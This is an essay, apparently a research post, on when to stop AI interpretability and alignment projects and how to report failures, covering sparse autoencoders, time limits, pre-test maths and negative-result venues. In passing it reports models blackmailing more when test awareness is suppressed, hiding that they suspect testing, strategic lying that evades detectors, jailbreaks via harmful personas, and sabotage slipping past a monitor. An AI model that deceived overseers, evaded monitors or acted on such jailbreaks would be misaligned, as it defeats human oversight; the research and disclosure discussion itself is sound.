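The researchers trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The unfamiliar requests came from a different harmful set, a set of harmless requests that look toxic, and some internal chat data. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and wrapped other harmful texts in innocent tasks, such as counting the words. The unfamiliar set used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples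 and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at layer 20.

The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a sparse probe handled familiar requests well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite.

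One possible reason was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and not on the model's conversations. The team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked no better. The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored less than 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

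The SAEs did help check the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed cues like this before the main comparison. Removing them also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

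Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a parallel study on many more datasets. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, sparse probes rarely beat dense ones, and did so only when the labels were badly corrupted or possibly when data were scarce. Kantamneni's group also found flaws in datasets without using an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Other groups reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour.

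The DeepMind team said its result was disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority because of this result and the other findings combined. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if it found an important and tractable direction or someone made significant progress on the known flaws.

### Would an earlier criterion have stopped the work sooner?

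A stopping criterion based on the team's original metrics probably wouldn't have helped. Nobody knew what reconstruction score would make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) useful, so any threshold would have been arbitrary. In the first six months after a 2023 Anthropic paper popularised SAEs, the team felt it learned little about whether they would work, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

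A more useful criterion would have named a practical task and a date. For example, the team could have agreed to stop improving SAEs unless one came close to matching a linear probe within six months on a task that mattered outside interpretability. A rough version of this test needs one SAE, one layer of a model and a few thousand labelled requests. Running it early might have saved several months, but the SAEs would have been cruder, and the team could reasonably have blamed a failure on that.

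It is less clear whether this test should have decided anything. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to the results by arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalise. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. Another commenter pointed out that a probe on SAE features starts at a disadvantage because it can learn only some of the functions that a dense probe can.

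Neel Nanda replied that the decision rested on several failures, including this one. He would have accepted an SAE that came close to the linear probe, but thought a large gap suggested the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had conceded in their report that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat the probe. The experiment lacked a positive control that could have settled this. The team could have created artificial activations from known concepts, given a sparse probe those exact concepts, and checked whether it generalised better than a dense probe. If it didn't, a real SAE's failure on the same test would be only weak evidence against the SAE.

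A criterion tied to this single test could therefore have ended the work for a partly mistaken reason. The harm would have depended on which work the team had to stop. The team still values SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. A group it supervised was studying why models make up facts when it came across features that respond to whether the model knows anything about the person or thing in question. Changing those features could make a model invent an answer or claim not to know. A ban on SAEs might have prevented that discovery, but a decision to stop pursuing better reconstruction scores probably wouldn't have.

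Later work also favours the narrower decision. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Their training objective was reconstruction, the same kind of target from which DeepMind had learned so little about SAEs, but they also tested the method on practical tasks. It helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and AI agents using it beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. A rule against all methods trained on reconstruction would have excluded this one too.

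### Two weeks and one extension

DeepMind's team now sets time limits. Its published advice distinguishes focused projects, which begin with a measurable task, from exploratory ones, which begin with curiosity. For an exploratory project, the advice is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a setting where a discovery would probably matter, such as real examples of a model deceiving its user.
2. Fix the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks, and to drop the direction if there is none.
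3. Step back every few days and ask what the main finding is.
4. At the end, look for an objective test of the finding, preferably with help from someone outside the project.
5. If there is no such test, stop, or set one further time limit and don't extend it again.

The test has to make sense without reference to interpretability. Finding a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence. It is better to show that adding a certain direction to the activations makes the model blackmail people more often. Researchers can choose the test after exploring, and a simple prediction about the model's behavior is enough.

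For example, in one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and noticed that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they generated the answers with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

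The team says that the right limit depends on the cost and length of the experiments, and that research on new architectures needs longer. The limit applies to a single approach, so a researcher who gives up on one after two weeks can try another on the same problem. The team bases this advice on its impression, from supervising many projects, that researchers more often persist too long than give up too early. It gives no count of either mistake.

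### The project that might have run out of time

The same post describes a different approach by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which starts with an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way.

One of his projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot is trained to play. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a precise goal. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have given them four weeks, so they might well have run out of time. DeepMind's team itself thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a measurable task from the start.

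The results appeared in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged each model's activations for each character. In all three models, the direction along which these averages varied most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones resembling the Assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for all the characters. In simulated therapy sessions and philosophical conversations about AI, the models drifted away from the Assistant end.

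The finding also led to a practical method. If **h** is the model's activation at some layer, **v** is the Assistant Axis and *τ* is a chosen minimum, the method changes the activation to:

**h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The method changes an activation only when its component along the axis is below *τ*. It then raises the component to *τ*, which keeps the model near its usual character. Without this method, jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. In the two models the researchers tried it on, the method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and *τ* partly based on results from these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

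DeepMind's team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group can safely relax its time limits. The group has early access to new models and private training data, where there is a lot to discover, and it has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. The first reason doesn't explain this project, because Lu and colleagues used Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that anyone can download. Judgement may explain it, but we can't tell how often such exploration succeeds without knowing how many of the group's other open-ended projects found nothing.

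In his argument about breakthroughs, Richard Ngo objects more to asking in advance how research will be useful than to time limits. He adds that thinking only about work that becomes useful within ten years creates a sense of scarcity, which he expects to steer people away from deep questions. DeepMind's team concedes that he may be right about where breakthroughs come from, and wants part of the field to work that way. But the team thinks researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher choosing an approach should probably be more practical. Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

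Ngo's examples, Newton and Darwin, are weak evidence for either side, since we don't hear about the people who followed their curiosity for 20 years and found nothing. Projects that end too early are just as hard to count, because they never produce the result that would reveal the mistake. Cammarata describes a possible exception in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Early interpretability researchers studied individual neurons, but many turned to tools such as SAEs after finding neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model they studied most, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata now attributes this mainly to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in the model's size or training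 data.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and large language models may differ from image models. If he is right, much of the field gave up a good approach because researchers had tested it on an unusually difficult model. A stopping rule applied to InceptionV1 alone would have led them to make the same mistake sooner.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), even Lindsey's team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, and now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so safety teams need tools that read activations. The team still does basic research on how models think. Others have kept to the original aim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues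 that researchers have made plenty of progress in finding simple and accurate descriptions of the mechanisms inside networks.

### When the test becomes the goal

If a project can continue only by passing a test, its researchers have a reason to pass it by any means. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector could score very well on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie.

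Work by Lindsey's team shows how easily this could happen. The team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which made the model misbehave more often. Many directions in the model's activations stopped it from mentioning the test, but some of these left its rate of blackmail unchanged. A team required to show fewer mentions could have chosen any of them and declared success. Requiring more blackmail instead would have been worse, since the team could then have chosen a direction that simply makes the model behave badly.

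The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research has to outperform simpler methods despite having overhead that those methods avoid. It also argues that the surviving projects will be those that meet the performance target, whether or not anyone has understood the model better. A kill criterion based on performance would add to this pressure, because missing the target would end the project.

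Teams can reduce the problem by withholding some tests until the end. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, and repeatedly tried to improve their scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For these failures, improving benchmark scores also improved the wider behaviour. However, the researchers chose failures that people already know how to measure, and an exploratory project usually has no such measure.

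### Why people carry on

Experiments in psychology suggest that people find it hard to abandon a choice they made themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play a company manager. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, and others inherited that choice from someone else. After learning how the funded division had done, they divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. Those who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million, roughly what students gave a division that had done well. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to reduce it and found that setting minimum targets beforehand helped.

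The participants were students spending imaginary money, and a researcher who has worked on a method for a year may know good reasons to continue that an outsider doesn't. But the experiments suggest that a team will judge its own disappointing result more kindly than someone else would.

Medical researchers often run a small pilot before a full trial, and reporting guidelines published in 2016 ask them to state any criteria they set in advance for going ahead. These progression criteria usually cover feasibility, such as how many patients agree to take part and how many stay to the end, because a pilot is normally too small to show whether the treatment works. Avery and colleagues (2017) recommended three outcomes instead of a yes or no: green to continue, amber to fix a problem first, and red to stop. An alignment team could treat a prototype in the same way. If its judge gives inconsistent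 verdicts or its containers keep crashing, the team has found a problem with its experimental setup but hasn't yet tested the training method.

Drug companies make "go/no-go" decisions between stages of development because each stage costs far more than the one before. After reviewing its failures, AstraZeneca introduced a stricter framework for these decisions, which included checking whether a drug acts on the right biological target and reaches the right tissue. Morgan and colleagues (2018) reported that the share of candidate drugs that completed the last major stage of trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But the company made other changes over the same period, including a large cut in the number of projects. The higher success rate doesn't show how many good drugs the company rejected, since being too cautious could also raise the rate.

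None of these results shows how often people obey a stopping rule once its conditions are met. AI research offers only scattered cases, such as three described earlier. The lab of AI agents kept to its planned verdict. Xun and the project on forecasting new abilities both treated a failed criterion as a reason to change the approach rather than to stop, although Xun later cancelled an experiment as the plan required. All 100 of the registered meta-analyses described earlier departed from their plans, so it would be surprising if teams kept more strictly to rules that could end their own work.

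### What a pre-test is worth

Suppose a team has an idea that would take 100 days to build and test fully. If the idea works, the result is worth 400 days of the team's time, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The team could first run a 5-day pre-test that passes 90% of ideas that work and 5% of ideas that don't. If the chance that the idea works is *p*, building it straight away has an expected value of:

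400*p* − 100

With a pre-test, the team builds only the ideas that pass. A working idea brings a net gain of 300 days and a failed one costs 100, so the expected value is:

0.9*p* × 300 − 0.05(1 − *p*) × 100 − 5

| Chance that the idea works | Build straight away | Pre-test first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −60 days | 17.5 days |
| 30% | 20 days | 72.5 days |
| 50% | 100 days | 127.5 days |
| 80% | 220 days | 210 days |

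In the 30% column, the pre-test avoids an average of 66.5 days of building ideas that don't work, loses 9 days through false stops and takes 5 days to run, for a net gain of 52.5 days. In the 80% column, it avoids only 19 days of building, loses 24 through false stops and still takes 5 days to run, for a net loss of 10 days.

Running the pre-test first and building straight away are equally good when the chance of success is 72%. Below 25%, building straight away loses money on average, so the alternative to the pre-test is doing nothing. The pre-test is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of success is above about 4%. It is most valuable at 25%, where the team would otherwise have no reason to prefer building to giving up.

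The assumption that a five-day pre-test catches 90% of real effects is optimistic, because a small experiment can easily miss a useful improvement, as the calculations for 200 scenarios showed. But if each idea has a 30% chance of working, the pre-test would still be worthwhile if it caught only about a third of the ideas that work, because most of its value comes from rejecting the ideas that don't.

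The argument for open exploration is strongest when success would be very valuable. If success were worth 4,000 days, the same pre-test would help only when the idea had less than about a 19% chance of working. A breakthrough may also be harder to recognise early, and if the pre-test identified only half of the ideas that work, that threshold would fall to about 4%. A team looking for a rare and very valuable discovery should therefore be reluctant to use a quick test that might miss it, although almost any team can claim to be looking for one.

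The calculation also assumes that a day saved is worth only one day, but a team with a long list of equally good ideas can get more value from it. With 1,000 days and ideas that each have an 80% chance of working, building everything would produce 8 successes. Running the pre-test first would produce about 9, even though it rejects some good ideas, because the team gets through more ideas. If each idea has a 30% chance, the pre-test raises the number of successes from 3 to about 7.6. So a pre-test can be worthwhile even for promising ideas if the team has many more waiting.

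A pre-test is less useful when an idea is quick to build. In the experiment with automated researchers, an AI agent needed about 30 minutes on one processor to train a model with each new method. If building the idea in the example took 10 days instead of 100, a pre-test would lower the expected value by about 10 days at a 30% chance of success, so the team should build the idea without one. The team would still need a null experiment, which protects against believing a false result no matter how little work went into it.

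### Doing the doubtful part first

Teams can save some effort without risking more false stops by changing the order of their work. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises starting with the parts of a project that will reduce uncertainty fastest. People tend to start with the parts they already know how to do, because those feel like progress.

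Suppose the alignment team needs a polished harness, which takes 30 days to build and has a 95% chance of working. It also needs to find out whether its training changes the model's behaviour, which takes 10 days by hand and has a 40% chance of a positive answer. The project needs both steps to succeed, so their order doesn't affect whether the team abandons it. If the team builds the harness first, it will spend an average of 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 39.5 days on the two steps. If it checks the training first, it will spend an average of 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 days.

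In general, if a step takes *T* days and succeeds with probability *p*, the team should begin with the step with the highest (1 − *p*)/*T*. That ratio is 0.06 for the check and less than 0.002 for the harness. The rule applies only if the steps can be done in any order and their outcomes are independent. Researchers on an exploratory project often can't use it because they don't yet know what the steps are.

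### Should a failed test end the project or start a review?

In the 80% row of the table, an idea that fails the pre-test still has about a 30% chance of working, so building it would be worth about 18 days on average. The pre-test does harm in this case because the rule forces the team to stop when the evidence still favors building. A team free to ignore the failure would lose only the five days spent on the pre-test. For ideas that started at 30%, the chance after a failure is about 4%, so stopping is clearly right.

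Although this seems to favour a review, a binding rule is safer unless the team has good evidence that its confidence in its ideas is justified. A review depends on an estimate of *p*, usually made by the people who had the idea. Suppose a team always believes its ideas have an 80% chance of working. If the true figure is 30%, it will overrule every failed pre-test and lose more than 50 days per idea compared with obeying the rule. If the true figure is 80%, it loses only 5 days by obeying the rule.

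An outside reviewer could do better than either, but needs to be quite good at telling good ideas from bad ones. Out of 100 ideas with a 30% chance of success, the pre-test would wrongly stop 3 and rightly stop about 66. Rescuing a good idea gains 300 days, and reviving a bad one wastes 100. For the reviews to do more good than harm, the reviewer must therefore be more than seven times as likely to rescue a given good idea as to revive a given bad one. Among ideas with an 80% chance of success, nearly any reviewer who isn't actively misled would help.

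DeepMind's team gives two versions of its stopping rule in the same post. The main instructions allow one extension, which has its own limit. Later, in response to the worry about missing breakthroughs, the post says researchers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and consciously decide to continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. The second version is much weaker, because researchers who like a project nearly always have more ideas. Under a stricter review, researchers would stop by default and would need someone outside the project to agree that new evidence justified continuing.

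The harm from a false stop also depends on whether anyone can restart the work. DeepMind's team stated what would bring it back to SAE research, and other groups continued that work in the meantime. If half of all wrongly stopped ideas were later revived without further loss, the pre-test in the example would be worthwhile up to an 82% chance of success instead of 72%. A strict rule is therefore more reasonable for an idea that several groups are pursuing than for one that only one team is likely to try.

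## What happens to the results of projects that fail?

Another group can revive a wrongly stopped project only if it knows that the project existed and why it ended. If a team stops a project under its stopping rule and reports nothing, other teams may spend months on the same idea. They may start out believing that it works, because only the teams with good results wrote papers.

Suppose ten teams try the same training method, each with its own 200 scenarios. The method's true effect is to lower misbehaviour by 2 points, well short of the 5 points that would make it worth having. With a standard error of 2.8 points, a measured fall has to exceed 5.5 points to be significant, which happens about 11% of the time. So roughly one team in ten gets a publishable result, and the fall it reports will average 6.9 points, more than three times the true effect. Pooling all ten results would reduce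 the standard error to 0.9 points, and a combined estimate near 2 would rule out a benefit of 5. But if only the significant result is published, an eleventh team sees one encouraging paper and none of the failures, even if all ten teams followed preregistered plans.

### How rarely do papers report a failure?

The clearest measurements of reporting bias in machine learning come from research on fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) sampled papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of physics. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned a positive or negative result, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

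Researchers write abstracts partly to promote their work, so these figures probably make the papers look more one-sided than they are. But the full papers had problems too. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a conventional solver on fluid problems, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster. Sixty of those 76 used a weak baseline. Many compared a rough neural network with a solver set to much higher accuracy, when the solver would have run faster at the network's accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the conventional solver was faster in seven.

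They also compared the 76 papers with 60 others that used physics-informed neural networks, a technique that is slower than conventional solvers on this kind of problem. Of the papers with a speed advantage to report, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. Only 8% of the others mentioned their relative speed there, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Some of those authors may have cared about something other than speed, so concealment may not explain the whole gap.

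AI safety doesn't seem to have a comparable count, and the bias there may take a different form. Showing that a model deceives its users is a success for the researchers, even though the finding is bad news. The results most likely to go unpublished are those from interventions that didn't help and tests in which the model behaved well. If those results are missing, the literature could be too optimistic about interventions and too pessimistic about models.

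Many failures never reach a reviewer because researchers don't write them up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of social-science experiments in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that researchers in the same study were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one. A new venue for negative results won't help much unless it also gives researchers a reason to write them up.

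### Where can a failed project go?

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from established methods that perform worse than expected in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. They think failures of established methods are easier to publish. A team that stops its own project has usually tried a new idea that didn't work, and several of the publication routes open in 2026 are poorly suited to that kind of result.

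Publishing in the NeurIPS main track is the most prestigious route and one of the narrowest. In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) invited authors to submit main-track papers under the label "Negative Results". The reviewing guidelines require such a paper to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question, so an experiment that just didn't turn out as hoped doesn't qualify. The team with 200 scenarios would probably need to show that a method many labs rely on doesn't work. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many authors chose the label. Its separate track for evaluations and datasets may suit a team whose own evaluation failed a null experiment, since one of that track's example papers reports negative results about tests of medical AI.

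The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a small community experiment and is now an official NeurIPS track, with its first papers due at the conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers call failures to reproduce a result as valuable as confirmations. But submissions must test claims from papers published at leading venues since 2025, so an alignment team could report that someone else's published training method failed when the team tried it, but not that its own unpublished method did. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) also requires each paper to pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) first, and the papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. Researchers do use this route, and a digest from TMLR (2026) for one week in May lists a newly certified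 reproducibility paper with Yann LeCun among its authors.

A team can also submit a paper on its own failed project to TMLR, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A null result from a well-run experiment can meet both conditions. TMLR has some standing, since it supplied 64 of the 88 papers in the NeurIPS 2026 journal track. More specialised journals look less promising. Karl and colleagues report little recent activity at an online journal for negative results in machine learning. *An alignment journal coming soon* describes a planned alignment journal that will at first favour theory and the empirical work that informs it.

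Workshops are more open to negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) takes four-page papers on several kinds of result, including techniques that many practitioners would have thought worth trying but that failed. The alignment team's result fits that description well, provided that the team can suggest an explanation. The workshop has published roughly 15 to 25 papers a year since 2020, according to its page in the ACL Anthology, and in 2025 it accepted 16 of 25 submissions. By comparison, Lee puts 2026 submissions to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, at nearly 20,000.

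A second workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), includes failures of alignment and safety training in its scope. Blaas, DCosta and colleagues (2026) ran it at ICLR in April. A full submission has to describe a problem, a solution from earlier literature, the disappointing outcome, and an investigation of why the solution failed. That investigation can take longer than discovering the failure, and a team that has just stopped a project to save time may not want to do it. The workshop also accepts two-page papers that need only describe a challenge and the outcome, which would probably suit such a team better.

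Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the main conferences should go further. Researchers could use the track to challenge published papers, including their own. In one of their examples, a new training algorithm seemed to beat a standard one only because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who noticed this reported it only on Twitter, thinking the field wouldn't value a paper about it. No major conference seems to have adopted the proposal. Critics with a broader argument can try the position paper track at NeurIPS (2025), which accepted 40 of 496 eligible papers in its first year.

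That leaves informal notes on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a team can post anything within a few days and reach many safety researchers. DeepMind's team released its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders this way. Schaeffer and colleagues object that blog and social media posts are not independently reviewed, may not last, and turn disputes into popularity contests. Public replies can partly substitute for peer review, as when Sam Marks and other experts criticized the DeepMind results, but a junior researcher's failed project is unlikely to get that much attention.

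### A registry for AI safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered a more ambitious remedy in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would register their protocols before running experiments, and a linked journal would promise to publish the results whatever they were, as with Registered Reports. The registry would also record experiments that nobody wrote up.

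Scher expected two main benefits. Researchers could see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Automated researchers could combine thousands of small negative results, far more than a person could, to forecast how AI systems will behave.

Scher nevertheless concluded that the registry's drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits. A failed project provides almost no evidence unless readers trust the people who ran it, so someone would have to check the quality of the entries, and the people best qualified to do that may have better uses for their time. Some safety research would stay private, and the registry would need many authors to put effort into a venue that their colleagues might not respect. It would also either publicise hazardous findings or leave conspicuous gaps that a novice could fill in. Scher suspected that the worry about gaps was too broad, since it would count against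 any clear map of the field.

The argument from automated researchers is stronger in 2026, now that AI agents invent and test alignment training methods. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of condensed safety papers, from which an AI working on a specific problem can choose what to read. But any bias in the papers carries over to the database. Chauhan measures that bias as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful, minus the share that hold up. In psychology this gives 92% − 36%, or 56 percentage points, but the calculation treats every failed replication as a false hypothesis, which is too harsh.

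Chauhan also estimates that AI research systems could amplify such a bias 2.18 times as they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge the resulting ideas. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it multiplies three factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) that Chauhan chose by analogy with other studies. There is better evidence that records of failure can help a model. Lee cites a 2025 study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. This result may not carry over to failed alignment projects, which lack the standard notation that chemical reactions have.

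Language models have also made it easier to turn experiment logs into a readable report, which weakens Scher's point about authors' effort but strengthens his point about quality, because weak reports become easier to produce too. Lee favours publishing failures but warns that publishing large numbers of them without curation could be worse than publishing none. Scher's verdict on the full registry therefore still seems right, unless somebody finds a way to check entries that takes little of experts' time. Private research also remains a problem. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis in which competing researchers benefit from sharing their failures only if the competition isn't too fierce, and competition among the leading AI companies probably is.

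Scher suggested two cheaper measures. Respected researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The first has happened to some extent. DeepMind's team has set an example, and NeurIPS now invites papers on negative results. No such grants seem to exist. The closest thing may be the financial help that ICLR offers some authors of short workshop papers, including those at ICBINB, but it pays for attending the conference, not for writing.

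The registry itself doesn't seem to exist either. The Project Registration Database, a wiki made for the LessWrong community, was a general attempt to record projects "before they implode and no one wants to write about them at all". There is no sign that safety researchers use it for their experiments. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a live database of research questions that tracks progress on each, and its title suggests the author knew of nothing similar.

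### What makes a failure informative?

How much a null result should change readers' minds depends on whether the experiment could have found an effect. Suppose readers think a training method has a 30% chance of lowering misbehaviour by 5 points and otherwise does nothing. A sound experiment with 500 scenarios would detect a 5-point fall 80% of the time, and a useless method would show no significant fall 97.5% of the time. If the experiment finds no significant fall, the chance that the method works drops to 8%:

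(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.975) = 0.08

With 200 scenarios, the same result would lower the chance only to about 20%. With 500 scenarios, the chance would also fall only to about 20% if readers saw a 50% chance that a bug had kept the training from taking effect. If they were certain of the bug, the chance would stay at 30%, which is Scher's point about competence. Readers therefore need to know the minimum detectable effect and have some reason to believe the experiment worked.

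Lee sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found nothing, and ambiguous cases. Sound null results are nearly always worth reporting, but a flawed experiment is worth reporting only if others are likely to make the same mistake. Researchers often can't tell which kind of failure they have. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) tested a deepfake detector with extra components for analysing an image's frequencies. The detector seemed to perform badly at first, but this was an artefact of the training recipe and disappeared when the researchers changed it. When they then used the same recipe to train versions with and without the extra components, the components brought no detectable gain, which was probably a real negative result.

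AI agents make the same mistake. The blog post *The Life of a Negative Result* describes 153 long runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a neural network. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful modification because of a scaling bug it had introduced. The models proposed similar ideas, and the better runs differed mainly in how the models ran experiments. For example, runs in which a model measured its own noise floor tended to rank near the top.

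An alignment team needs both a positive control for the harness and a check that the intervention took place, because the harness can work even when the training has no effect on the model. Xun's correction would have failed this check because the software had never applied it.

A report should also say what would justify trying again, because a failure usually applies to only one recipe. In the training runs, Opus 5 retried a setting it had rejected, after the rest of the recipe had changed, and the result beat its previous best. Another AI system, working on the Riemann hypothesis, found that all 650 of its first conjectures failed. For 106 candidates, it recorded how each had failed and what would justify another attempt, and it read this list before the next round.

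For the alignment team, a useful report could be as short as this:

- In 800 scenarios, misbehaviour fell by 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 3.3, so a 5-point benefit is unlikely.
- The design had an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 4 points.
- The harness detected a known 5-point difference between two other models, and the trained model had learned its training examples.
- The team tested one model and one training run, so another random seed might give a different result.
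- The question is worth reopening for a much larger model, or with ten times as much training data.

A team that followed its plan will already have most of these figures, so the report might take a day or two to write.

### Recording a result without revealing it

Some failures are dangerous to describe in full. Suppose the stopped project was developing a monitor to catch sabotage by AI agents, and the team found one kind of sabotage that always gets past it. Developers who use similar monitors would learn of the weakness from a full report, but attackers would also learn how to exploit it. A future model might learn the trick too, if the report is in its training data. The team could tell the affected developers first and publish the details after those developers have fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws.

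A failed attempt to make a model perform a dangerous task is usually safer to report than a successful one. The team can publish the number of trials and the upper bound on the success rate while withholding the prompts, especially those that nearly worked. Even if the result is harmless, the team may want to keep its scenarios private to keep them out of future models' training data.

Preregistration complicates this, because a team can't always predict whether a result will be hazardous. Scher argues that registration shouldn't oblige anyone to publish dangerous findings, and points out that silence after registering can also reveal information.

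A registry could handle such cases by storing a hash of the full report, along with its date and a public status such as "completed, details withheld". The team should add a long random string to the report before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short report, hash each guess and look for a match. The Project Registration Database already uses an outside timestamping service, which would establish the date.

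Readers can't learn the outcome from a hash, so someone they trust would have to read the report. An administrator could do this and publicly confirm only whether the method worked, failed or gave an unclear result. For the most sensitive projects, the administrator could confirm only that the experiment had finished, which would still help. If a registry lists ten tests of a method, with one success, six failures and three sealed results, readers know that between 10% and 40% of the tests succeeded, whereas without the registry they might see only the success.

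If teams sealed only their dangerous results, however, each seal would show that there was something worth looking for. The registry could avoid this by letting teams seal entries for any reason, including commercial ones, or by sealing every entry for its first year. With a year's delay, the registry would prevent much less duplicated work. To prevent some of that duplication, a team about to start on an idea could ask the administrator whether anyone had tried it, and the administrator could put the two teams in touch if the earlier one agreed.
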